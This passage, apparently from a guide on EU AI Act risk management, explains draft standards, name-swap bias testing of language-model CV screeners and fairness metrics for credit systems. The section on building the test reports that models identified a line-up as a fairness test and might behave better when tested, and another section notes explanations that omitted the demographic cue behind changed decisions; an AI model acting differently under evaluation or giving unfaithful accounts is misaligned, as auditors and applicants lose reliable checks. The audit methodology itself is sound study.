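The draft uses four linked terms to describe how harm comes about. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with a long extract from the draft, reproduces the definitions of three of them. The fourth, "risk scenario", is used here in its ordinary sense of the course of events that exposes someone to the hazard.

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
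| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model gives lower scores to CVs with foreign-sounding names |
| Risk scenario | The events that lead to exposure | An employer runs 300 applications for a shop job through the screener and tells the recruiter to read the top 20 |
| Hazardous situation | People are exposed to the hazard | One applicant ranks 26th, but would have ranked 17th with a local-sounding name |
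| Harm | Injury, damage to health or interference with a fundamental right | The recruiter never opens the CV, and the applicant loses the chance of an interview because of a presumed ethnic origin |

Separating the links helps a provider see which one each measure affects. Removing names acts on the hazard. Having the recruiter read 60 CVs changes the scenario but leaves the model as biased as before. A test that compares scores measures only the hazard, so the provider also needs to know how employers use the ranking.

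The definitions also affect the size of the risk. Suppose 20,000 applicants a year have foreign-sounding names, and the screener gives 8,000 of them a lower score than it would give the same CV with a local name. As a result 600 drop off a shortlist, and recruiters who check the near misses put 200 back. The probability that one of these applicants loses an interview is then

(600 − 200) / 20,000 = 2%

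Subtracting the 200 is legitimate, because under the draft the probability of harm includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting it. However, the draft defines interference with a right as an impairment of its protection, whether or not the person suffers any detriment or knows about it. On that reading, a lower score may already be harm even if the applicant still gets the interview, and the probability is 8,000 / 20,000, or 40%. Courts may not go that far. A provider would still be wise to record both figures, since if it applied its criterion only to the 2%, it could miss that the model marks down two in five of these applicants.

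Severity does not have to be a number. An earlier version of the definition, quoted in a companion draft of October 2025, listed factors for providers to consider: the number of people affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether it falls on children. The May 2026 definition omits this list, but an annex covers how to assess the extent of an interference, according to the contents list from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

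The draft's idea of a vulnerable group is broad enough that it can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood. The vulnerability can also be temporary, such as after losing a job. A CV screener ranks many unemployed people, so its provider may have to treat a large share of the applicants as vulnerable.

### A minimum list of risk sources

A provider also needs to know which hazards to look for, and the draft gives examples in an annex. Schnitzer and colleagues, most of them engineers at Siemens, instead extracted a list from the Act itself.

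The study split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 obligations. Four raters sorted these into 27 that address a risk specific to AI, 40 that require running a process and 20 that require producing documents. The raters named the risk behind each obligation they considered AI-specific, and two researchers merged the names into 40 **risk sources**.

Several apply directly to a CV screener:

- unrepresentative or biased data (Article 10);
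- harmful bias in the model (Article 13);
- automation bias, where people rely too much on the system's output (Article 14);
- lack of robustness, and bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops (Article 15).

Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to look for all foreseeable risks. The list omits distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those used in development. For systems built on language models, it also has no entry for a model supplier replacing the model, and prompt sensitivity fits only under the general heading "lack of robustness".

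The list and the draft standard have different purposes. The entry "harmful model bias" can prompt a provider to look for a hazard, but the provider still has to work out who could suffer harm, how, and how often. The list also depends on the judgement of four raters from the same institution, who agreed least on which obligations concern AI-specific risks. Three entries on sensitive data come from Article 10(5), whose content the Omnibus has since moved to Article 4a.

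### Where the drafts stand

No official result of the vote on prEN 18228 had appeared by early December 2026. The comment stage, called the enquiry, began in May. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German comment period for the bilingual text ended on 11 November. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The high-risk requirements start to apply eight months later, and the Commission still has to assess and cite the standard in that time.

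A provider of a system built on a language model will need several companion standards as well:

- **prEN 18283, on bias.** DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. It covers bias in data and bias from algorithm design, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Applicants may object to bias that neither company minds.
- **prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.** The risk management draft refers to this part as a source of its own requirements, so providers will have to read the two together.
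- **prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness.** DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft for January 2027. In August 2026 the committee also started a separate part 4 on accuracy, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records, which suggests that accuracy may move out of part 2.
- **EN 18286, on quality management.** This one is furthest along. The catalogue page for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, with publication planned for 4 August. It lists the standard as neither published nor harmonised.

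A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the vote after a positive enquiry, and that the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, but CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default for standards in general, under a reform that starts in late 2026.

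An objection to prEN 18228 sent in during the autumn could therefore be well founded and still not change the first edition. But EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, so prEN 18228 might too. Citation isn't automatic. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together.

### Does product safety suit fundamental rights?

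Critics often say that methods made for machines and medical devices are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a 2025 article by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit on the tensions that arise because the Act pursues both product safety and the protection of fundamental rights.

The draft keeps the product-safety idea of acceptable risk, which depends on society's current values. That works tolerably well for the risk of a burn from a kettle, which most people run and understand. It works less well for rights, which exist partly to protect minorities from what the majority is willing to accept. Name bias in hiring, for example, would still be unlawful even if most people in a country were untroubled by it.

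A second difficulty is that product safety engineers assess how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, while a court asks whether an interference with a person's right was justified. A low rate of harm does not by itself justify the interference that one applicant suffered. For what the draft calls absolute rights, which nobody may limit in any circumstances, there can be no acceptable rate of harm.

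The draft includes provisions meant to address this. It distinguishes absolute rights from qualified ones, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions, and identifies rights that private companies have a particular legal duty to protect. A note recommends consulting affected people when setting acceptability criteria, and the draft allows others, such as charities or advocacy groups, to represent them. However, the annex on fundamental rights is "informative", meaning it gives guidance but contains no requirements.

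The method also has a practical defence. The Act applies its own definition of risk to fundamental rights, so the drafters had little choice but to use it. A language model will make some errors, and without a numerical limit a provider could replace testing with written assurances. The limit is most useful as a rule that the provider must not release the screener above 1%. It is much less convincing as permission to release it below 1%, because discrimination law still applies.

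### Who writes the standard

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees this work. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group argued that the public cannot find out who sits on JTC 21 or whose interests the members represent, that the minutes are secret, and that large technology companies dominate. When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no such documents. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

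Secrecy matters more here than in an ordinary trade association because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to such standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

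Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It states that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to use its means to encourage more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

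CEN and CENELEC had set out their position earlier, in an annex to the Commission's February reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, but any interested party can comment during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond usual practice for other standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes the newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is explicitly not an official statement of the standards bodies.

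The European Commission added that the work needs technical experts from industry, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems. According to a 2025 questionnaire it cited, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. An association for small businesses chairs the working group drafting prEN 18228.

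These facts weaken the claim that big companies dominate, but don't refute it. The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and a head count doesn't show who has the time to write the text. Outsiders can't check either side's account without affiliations and minutes. The public enquiry is also a weaker safeguard if the committee can leave the comments for the next edition.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would replace the one from 2012. CEN and CENELEC support faster standard-setting but argue that parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the current system.

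### Guidance in the meantime

Until the Commission cites a standard, providers have to show compliance by other means. The options listed in the 2025 draft of EN 18286 include common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards and a company's own technical solution. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications but said it could issue guidance to fill the gap.

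The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in November 2025. It covers risks to fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights over their data, with technical measures for each. A company building a CV screener can use many of these measures. But the guidance is written for EU institutions under their own data protection law, and it follows ISO 31000, a general risk standard with a broader concept of risk than the Act's. Following the guidance can help a provider find hazards, but it does not show compliance with Article 9.

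Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is closer to the Act. In December 2025, the agency drew on a national trial with companies to publish 16 guides, including one on the risk management system, along with checklists. They are not binding, and an authority in another country may read Article 9 differently. AESIA planned to revise them as the Omnibus and the European standards developed, so a provider that uses them should record which version it followed.

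## CV screening: changing only the name

A provider that suspects name bias in its CV screener can run the same CV under two names and compare the decisions. This is called **counterfactual probing**, in which the tester changes one attribute, keeps everything else the same and looks for a systematic difference in the output. The method suits Article 9 because it produces a number that the provider can compare with a threshold set in advance. Hiring is its best-studied use, and researchers have tested dozens of language models this way. Their results conflict, and a provider should understand the main reasons before designing its own test.

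### From employers to language models

The method comes from research on human employers. In a **correspondence study**, researchers send employers fictitious job applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known one in 2004, on employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks in that study than distinctively Black ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the overall gap in their study at 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer.

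Language models are easier to test than employers, who may notice if they receive the same CV under two names. A model normally handles each request without memory of the last, so a tester can submit identical text under as many names as necessary. The tester can also submit it twice under the same name to see how much the answers vary by chance.

### A changed word and a changed person

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the underlying idea a formal definition. A decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features and Ŷ the model's decision. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

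P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means that the attribute is set to a value. For a person with features x and attribute a, the left side is the probability of a decision given their actual attribute, and the right side is the probability of the same decision if their attribute were different.

To calculate the right side, the analyst infers the person's background factors, such as temperament, from the known facts, changes the attribute, and then updates everything the attribute influences. In one of the paper's examples, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one ethnic group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer doesn't ask about ethnicity, so changing only the driver's ethnicity would leave the price the same. But if the driver had belonged to another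 group, they might have driven a blue car and paid a lower premium.

Swapping "Anna" for "Thomas" on a CV changes only the name. If Anna had been a man, other details might also be different, such as a two-year gap for parental leave. A screener that marks down career gaps can therefore pass every name-swap test and still violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues show that a model is certain to satisfy this definition if it uses only features that gender does not influence, but few lines of a CV would qualify.

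*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the full definition first requires someone to choose which alternative world to compare with the real one. For example, they must decide whether Anna, as a man, would have taken the same degree or applied for this job at all. That requires a causal theory of how gender shapes careers, and people will dispute any such theory. Replacing a name doesn't require one, but the test shows only whether the model reacts to the name.

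### What the audits found

Two audits from 2024 had already reached different results. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job advert. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Rozado (2026) adds in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* that they favoured White-associated names and disadvantaged Black men.

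In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight models that write out an assessment. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. Each model gave every version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

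Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across model generations, copying the design of the Kline study. Fourteen models each answered "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.12 points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gender gap also reversed. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. The researchers suspect the cause is the training that suppliers use to make models behave acceptably, but they did not test this.

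More recent models look better still. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much above half a point. The study used only 12 basic profiles per field and very short prompts, so its results are reassuring about the models but are weak evidence about any particular product.

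Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that short prompts can hide bias in hiring decisions. They told every model not to discriminate, and with a simple prompt, gaps in interview rates stayed close to zero. They then added details that a real employer would supply: a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps reached 15 points with some combinations of model, added context and anti-discrimination instruction.

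These gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted all mention of diversity from Meta's text. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning did not help to detect the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

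This is probably the most important result in the literature for a provider, because a screener used by fifty employers runs with fifty different job adverts and company descriptions. If a test with the demonstration prompt finds no bias, that result may not hold for any of them. The provider needs to test with customers' actual texts or restrict what customers can add.

The order in which a model sees CVs can matter as much as the names on them. Rozado showed 22 models two CVs at a time for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the candidate listed first in 63.5%. When the same models scored each CV separately, the gender difference was negligible. In a similar experiment in *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its preferred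 position 92.8% of the time when the two candidates differed in gender, so the name rarely changed the outcome. The order effect was much smaller in the newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, but still at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

A candidate's name can also influence a model that only summarises CVs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 synthetic CVs. The names affected how the summaries framed candidates, and these small differences made later hiring judgements less stable. A provider that sells a summariser therefore has to trace how names affect the judgements based on its summaries.

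### Why the directions differ

Studies disagree partly because developers keep changing how they train their models. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because results differ even for the same model. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues asked it for ratings, but men and White applicants when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two more audits in its literature review, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in CV screening, and the other found none.

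GPT-4o-mini's results depended heavily on what the tester changed. It preferred female candidates in side-by-side choices, but when Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, its figures were about 1% higher for men. Their study used 2,484 CVs in twelve versions each, and all five models gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in more than the name. A male version might describe a "decisive" professional and "technical lead", while a female version might describe an "empathetic" professional and "people manager".

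To separate the effects of name and wording, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and tested male and female names with both male and female wording. When the wording was the same, GPT-4o-mini gave CVs with a male name, title and pronouns a salary 0.4% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so the gap had come from the wording. In other models, both mattered. For DeepSeek in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the name and pronouns accounted for 59% of the difference. Someone who read only the main result could easily mistake it for a reaction to names.

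Mistakes in the analysis can also make a system look biased. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to do worse. But the two groups in that part had different applications, which averaged 2.96 and 3.39 before any rewording. The effect disappeared once the researchers compared the same applications, as an audit is meant to do.

A published audit therefore can't tell a provider which way its own screener leans, only that name bias is a risk worth testing for.

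### Building the test

Gender and ethnic origin are the obvious attributes to test, and a tester can signal age through a graduation date. The choice depends on where employers will use the system. American lists of Black and White names are of little use in Europe, where testers need names common among each country's minorities. Because the applicants are invented, testers need no special-category data about real people.

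Names also suggest class, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate its effect from that of race. A screener may mark down a particular foreign name because it suggests poor parents. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single name. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group. A provider can also add majority names with different class associations. If these lose as many interviews as the minority names, class is a likely explanation, but the applicants are still disadvantaged.

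Equal treatment of a name proves little about a group if the model does not connect the two, so that connection is also worth checking. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify the applicants' race and gender, the answers generally matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The models that Keita and colleagues tested recognised the White versions in only 8% of cases, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

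To build the pairs, the provider takes CVs that resemble those of real applicants and replaces the name everywhere, including in email addresses and references. A short script should confirm that nothing else differs. Adding a version without any name takes little effort and can reveal effects that a comparison of two names would miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored CVs with names lower than the nameless control, and others scored them higher. The CVs should then pass through the complete product. The systems described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* parse, score and shortlist in separate stages, and if the parser drops foreign qualifications, even a fair scoring stage cannot take them into account.

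Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one profile under four different names. The models declared a tie every time, and when asked in an open question what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. However, they also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie is the right answer for otherwise identical CVs, so it cannot show whether the models were suppressing a preference.

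Providers should therefore avoid such obvious line-ups. When the researchers mixed in candidates of different quality, the models' responses identified the exercise as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. If a screener scores CVs one at a time, the provider can send the two versions as separate requests among ordinary CVs. If it ranks a batch, the provider should also vary the order of the CVs. Otherwise, the provider may mistake a bias towards CVs at the top of the list for a bias towards a name.

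Before running the test, the provider sets the metric, the threshold and the number of comparisons. It then runs every version several times, applies its chosen statistical test, and records enough for somebody else to repeat the work: the model version, full prompt, settings, names, CVs, raw answers and date. The record should also include tests the screener failed. An authority that sees only the final successful run cannot tell whether the provider fixed a problem or kept trying until the result looked good.

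### A worked example

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 CVs, each once under a name from list A and once under a name from list B.

| | Shortlisted under B | Rejected under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortlisted under A** | 240 | 62 |
| **Rejected under A** | 38 | 660 |

The decision changes for 62 + 38 = 100 CVs, so the **flip rate** is 10%. The screener shortlists 302 CVs under A and 278 under B, so the **net gap** is 24 CVs, or 2.4 percentage points in favour of A.

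Could a gap of 24 be chance? The 900 CVs with the same result under both names cannot help answer this. If the names made no difference, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from 50–50. With b for the CVs shortlisted only under A and c for those shortlisted only under B,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (62 − 38)² / 100 = 5.76

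If the names had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this large about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). By the usual 5% convention, the provider has found a bias towards A. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 5.29 (p ≈ 0.021). The provider should choose which formula to use before running the test.

The confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points, so the true gap could be trivial, or it could be larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among American employers. The interval is more useful here than the p-value, which doesn't measure how much the bias matters.

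Two common practices, reusing CVs and testing many attributes, can make the result look stronger than it is. If the 1,000 pairs come from only 50 CVs, each with 20 pairs of names, they are not 1,000 independent observations. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they calculated their margins of error by posting. A provider that tests many attributes will sometimes find a "significant" difference by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the limit falls to 1%, and 0.016 would no longer be significant.

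### Why identical CVs need a second run

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the name change may not have caused all of the 100 flips in the example. The provider can check this by running each version again unchanged.

If changing the name flips 10% of decisions, most of those flips are random if rerunning identical CVs flips 9%, and most are due to the name if it flips only 1%. Random flips affect the net gap less because they go in both directions and tend to cancel out. GPT-3.5 changed its decision in 1,396 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, 953 in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black one. Some of those flips may be random, because the researchers wrongly assumed that a temperature of zero guarantees identical answers, but chance alone would hardly ever produce such an uneven split.

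Subtracting the rerun rate from the flip rate seems the natural way to isolate the effect of the name, but it understates that effect. Suppose a CV has a probability p of reaching the shortlist under name A and q under name B. If the runs are independent, the flip rate between names exceeds the average rerun rate by

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

With chances of 60% and 50%, the excess is only 0.1², or one percentage point. A name that lowers an applicant's chance by ten percentage points would therefore barely raise the flip rate, but the net gap would be the full ten points.

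The net gap, by contrast, can miss a real effect when flips in opposite directions cancel out. A screener might favour women for nursing jobs and men for warehouse jobs, with 50 flips in each direction. The net gap and McNemar's statistic would then both be zero. If identical reruns almost never change the decision, those 100 flips still show that the name has an effect, and splitting the results by job would show where. Rozado found that models were more likely to choose the woman in professions with a higher share of women, so this concern is realistic. A provider should report the flip rate, the rerun rate and the net gap together.

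Random variation also complicates the threshold. The example provider in earlier sections allows the name to change no more than 1% of decisions. To show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 1%, there can be at most four flips in 1,000 pairs. A screener that changes 9% of its decisions on identical reruns cannot pass, even if it has no name bias. The provider could take the majority decision from several runs, at several times the cost, or decide before the test on separate limits for name effects and random changes.

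### What removing the name leaves behind

If a screener fails the test, removing the names will make it pass any further name swap, because the model no longer sees what the tester changes. Gaebler and colleagues point out that this offers limited assurance, since information about the applicant can reach the model in other ways. When they removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the differences in selection between groups hardly changed. Some of those differences may reflect qualifications, which a comparison of real applicants cannot rule out.

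Karvonen and Marks tested one such route by adding a line about membership of a university's alumni network to CVs without names. The universities were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White and of comparable standing (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A university can signal prestige or region as well as race, but further evidence suggests that race played a part. The researchers had used separate examples to locate the patterns inside the models that correspond to race, and neutralising these patterns also reduced the university effect.

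This technique was the most effective remedy in the study. It kept gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested, with only a small loss of general ability in most of the models. It requires access to a model's internal calculations, so a firm that rents a closed model over the internet can use it only if the supplier cooperates.

Any firm can extend its own test beyond names, for example by swapping a women's football club for a men's one, or "empathetic" for "decisive". Changing the wording seems well worth trying, because in Keita and colleagues' experiment male-coded wording raised every model's salary estimate in both recruiter roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

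The more of the CV the provider changes, though, the harder the result is to interpret. A hobby is easy to replace, but changing the university or removing parental leave might also change what an employer can infer about the candidate's experience. The provider then has to decide again which alternative person to imagine.

### Applicants who use the employer's model

A screening model can also be unfair in ways unrelated to the applicant's identity. Many people now write their applications with a language model, and models tend to rate text like their own more highly. Name swaps don't detect this bias, because the two versions of the CV are identical apart from the name.

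Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. When the same models acted as recruiters, most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the recruiter's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

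The effect is much weaker when every applicant uses AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score the letters. When the evaluators also had the CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. The evaluators agreed more on which models wrote the worst letters, and they consistently gave low scores to letters from two small models that run on an ordinary laptop. In the worst combination of writers and evaluator, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones solely because of which model wrote their letters.

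Pagan and colleagues trace most of this to style, such as readability and how closely the letter echoes the job advert. A provider could therefore try to remedy it by adding a separate step that extracts qualifications and experience into a standard form, so that the scoring model never receives the applicant's prose. Xu and colleagues tried lighter measures, including telling the model to ignore where a CV came from and taking a majority vote with smaller models, and reduced the preference for AI-written CVs by 17% to 63%.

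Article 9 less clearly requires any of this than it requires testing for name bias, because the choice of a writing tool is not a protected characteristic. But if people with less money or weaker digital skills are more likely to write their own CVs or use a free model, the disadvantage may fall on groups that the law protects, and a provider can now foresee it. The test is the same in principle, with one screener assessing versions of one candidate's CV by several writers. The pairs need more care, because a model that "improves" a CV may also add qualifications that the candidate doesn't have.

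### What the result proves under Article 9

A well-built name swap can show that the name changed the decisions, because only the name differs and reruns account for chance. Few bias tests support a causal claim like this. The result is also close to the legal idea of direct discrimination, which Deman describes as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Two applicants whose CVs differ only in the name are in about as comparable a situation as possible. A failed test doesn't establish a legal violation, but it makes it hard for the provider to argue afterwards that the risk was unknown or too vague to act on.

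The risk management file might show a net gap of 2.4 points with names and none after they are removed. Human recruiters are a poor benchmark for any remaining bias. A net gap of 2 points would be similar to the one among American employers, but nothing in Article 9 makes a bias acceptable just because people share it.

A passed test might show only that changing the name altered fewer than 1% of decisions with this model version, this prompt and these CVs. The test measures the hazard and not any resulting harm to applicants. It also does not establish that the screener is unbiased, because the provider has not tested other attributes, other employers' texts or the next version of the model.

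The test also does not show whether the screener selects suitable applicants. A screener that rejects every applicant, or picks them at random with the same odds, has no name bias. A screener that treats each pair identically may still shortlist far fewer women than men because it penalises career gaps. The provider has to compare outcomes between groups to detect this.

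## Credit decisions: comparing outcomes between groups

A lending system may turn down one group more often because of where its members live or the work they do. To detect this, the provider has to compare groups using a **group metric**, such as the approval rate or the share of wrong refusals.

Differences in outcomes between groups are hard to interpret because even a large gap can contain little unequal treatment by the lender. In the United States in 2023, lenders rejected 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, attributes most of the racial gap in rejections to differences in applicants' risk, such as lower credit scores and higher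 debt. One or two percentage points remain, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of that remainder.

### Four group metrics

Let A be the applicant's group. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan, and Ŷ = 1 if the system approves it.

- **Demographic parity**, or statistical parity: both groups have the same approval rate.
  P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)
- **Equal opportunity**: creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups.
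  P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)
- **Equalised odds**: equal opportunity holds, and applicants who would not repay also have the same chance of approval in both groups.
  P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1
- **Predictive parity**: approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups.
  P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

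*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) traces equal opportunity and equalised odds to Hardt and colleagues (2016), and predictive parity to Chouldechova (2017). A lender usually can't satisfy all three definitions at once, even though each sounds reasonable.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and the model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others in both.

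| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 800 | 600 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 720 | 540 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 40 | 80 |
| All approved | 760 | 620 |
| **Approval rate** | **76%** | **62%** |
| **Creditworthy share of those approved** | **94.7%** | **87.1%** |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But it fails demographic parity, because Group 2's approval rate is 0.82 times Group 1's. It also fails predictive parity, because a larger share of the approved applicants in Group 2 will default.

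If p is the creditworthy share of a group, the approval rate is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

The approval rate therefore rises with p, so two groups with different values of p will have different approval rates even if their error rates are the same. The only exception is a model that approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would be useless to a lender.

Correcting one metric makes another worse. To reach demographic parity, the lender could approve 140 more people from Group 2. Only 60 of the 380 people it rejected there are creditworthy. If the model cannot distinguish those 60 from the rest, about 22 of the 140 would repay and 118 would not. The lender could also reject 140 more people from Group 1, which would help nobody. To reach predictive parity while still approving the same creditworthy people, it would have to cut the bad loans in Group 2 from 80 to 30. An applicant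 who would not repay would then have a 7.5% chance of approval in Group 2 and a 20% chance in Group 1.

A compromise is to compare only similar applicants. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of **conditional demographic parity**, under which men and women with the same credit score have the same chance of approval. The result depends on which factors the provider holds constant. Holding income constant is easy to defend, but holding postcode constant could hide the discrimination that the test is meant to find.

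For a credit system, equal opportunity is probably the best starting point, because it measures how often the system refuses people who would have repaid. But some of the difference between 800 and 600 may come from earlier discrimination, for example if lenders charged Group 2 higher interest, which made its loans harder to repay. Equal opportunity does not correct for this, so a provider should also report the approval rates.

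A lender learns who repays only among the people it approves, so it can calculate predictive parity from its own records but has to estimate the other error rates. It might estimate them by checking whether rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere. A software firm that builds a credit product on a bought language model has no repayment records and needs a lender to supply them.

### Gaps that come from chance

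In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) applied two of these metrics to ten open language models. They converted loan records from Germany, Ghana and the United States into text, asked each model for a decision, and compared the results for women and men. For Gemma-2-9b-it on the American data, the two metrics showed gaps in opposite directions, of 4 points in approvals and 13 points in equal opportunity.

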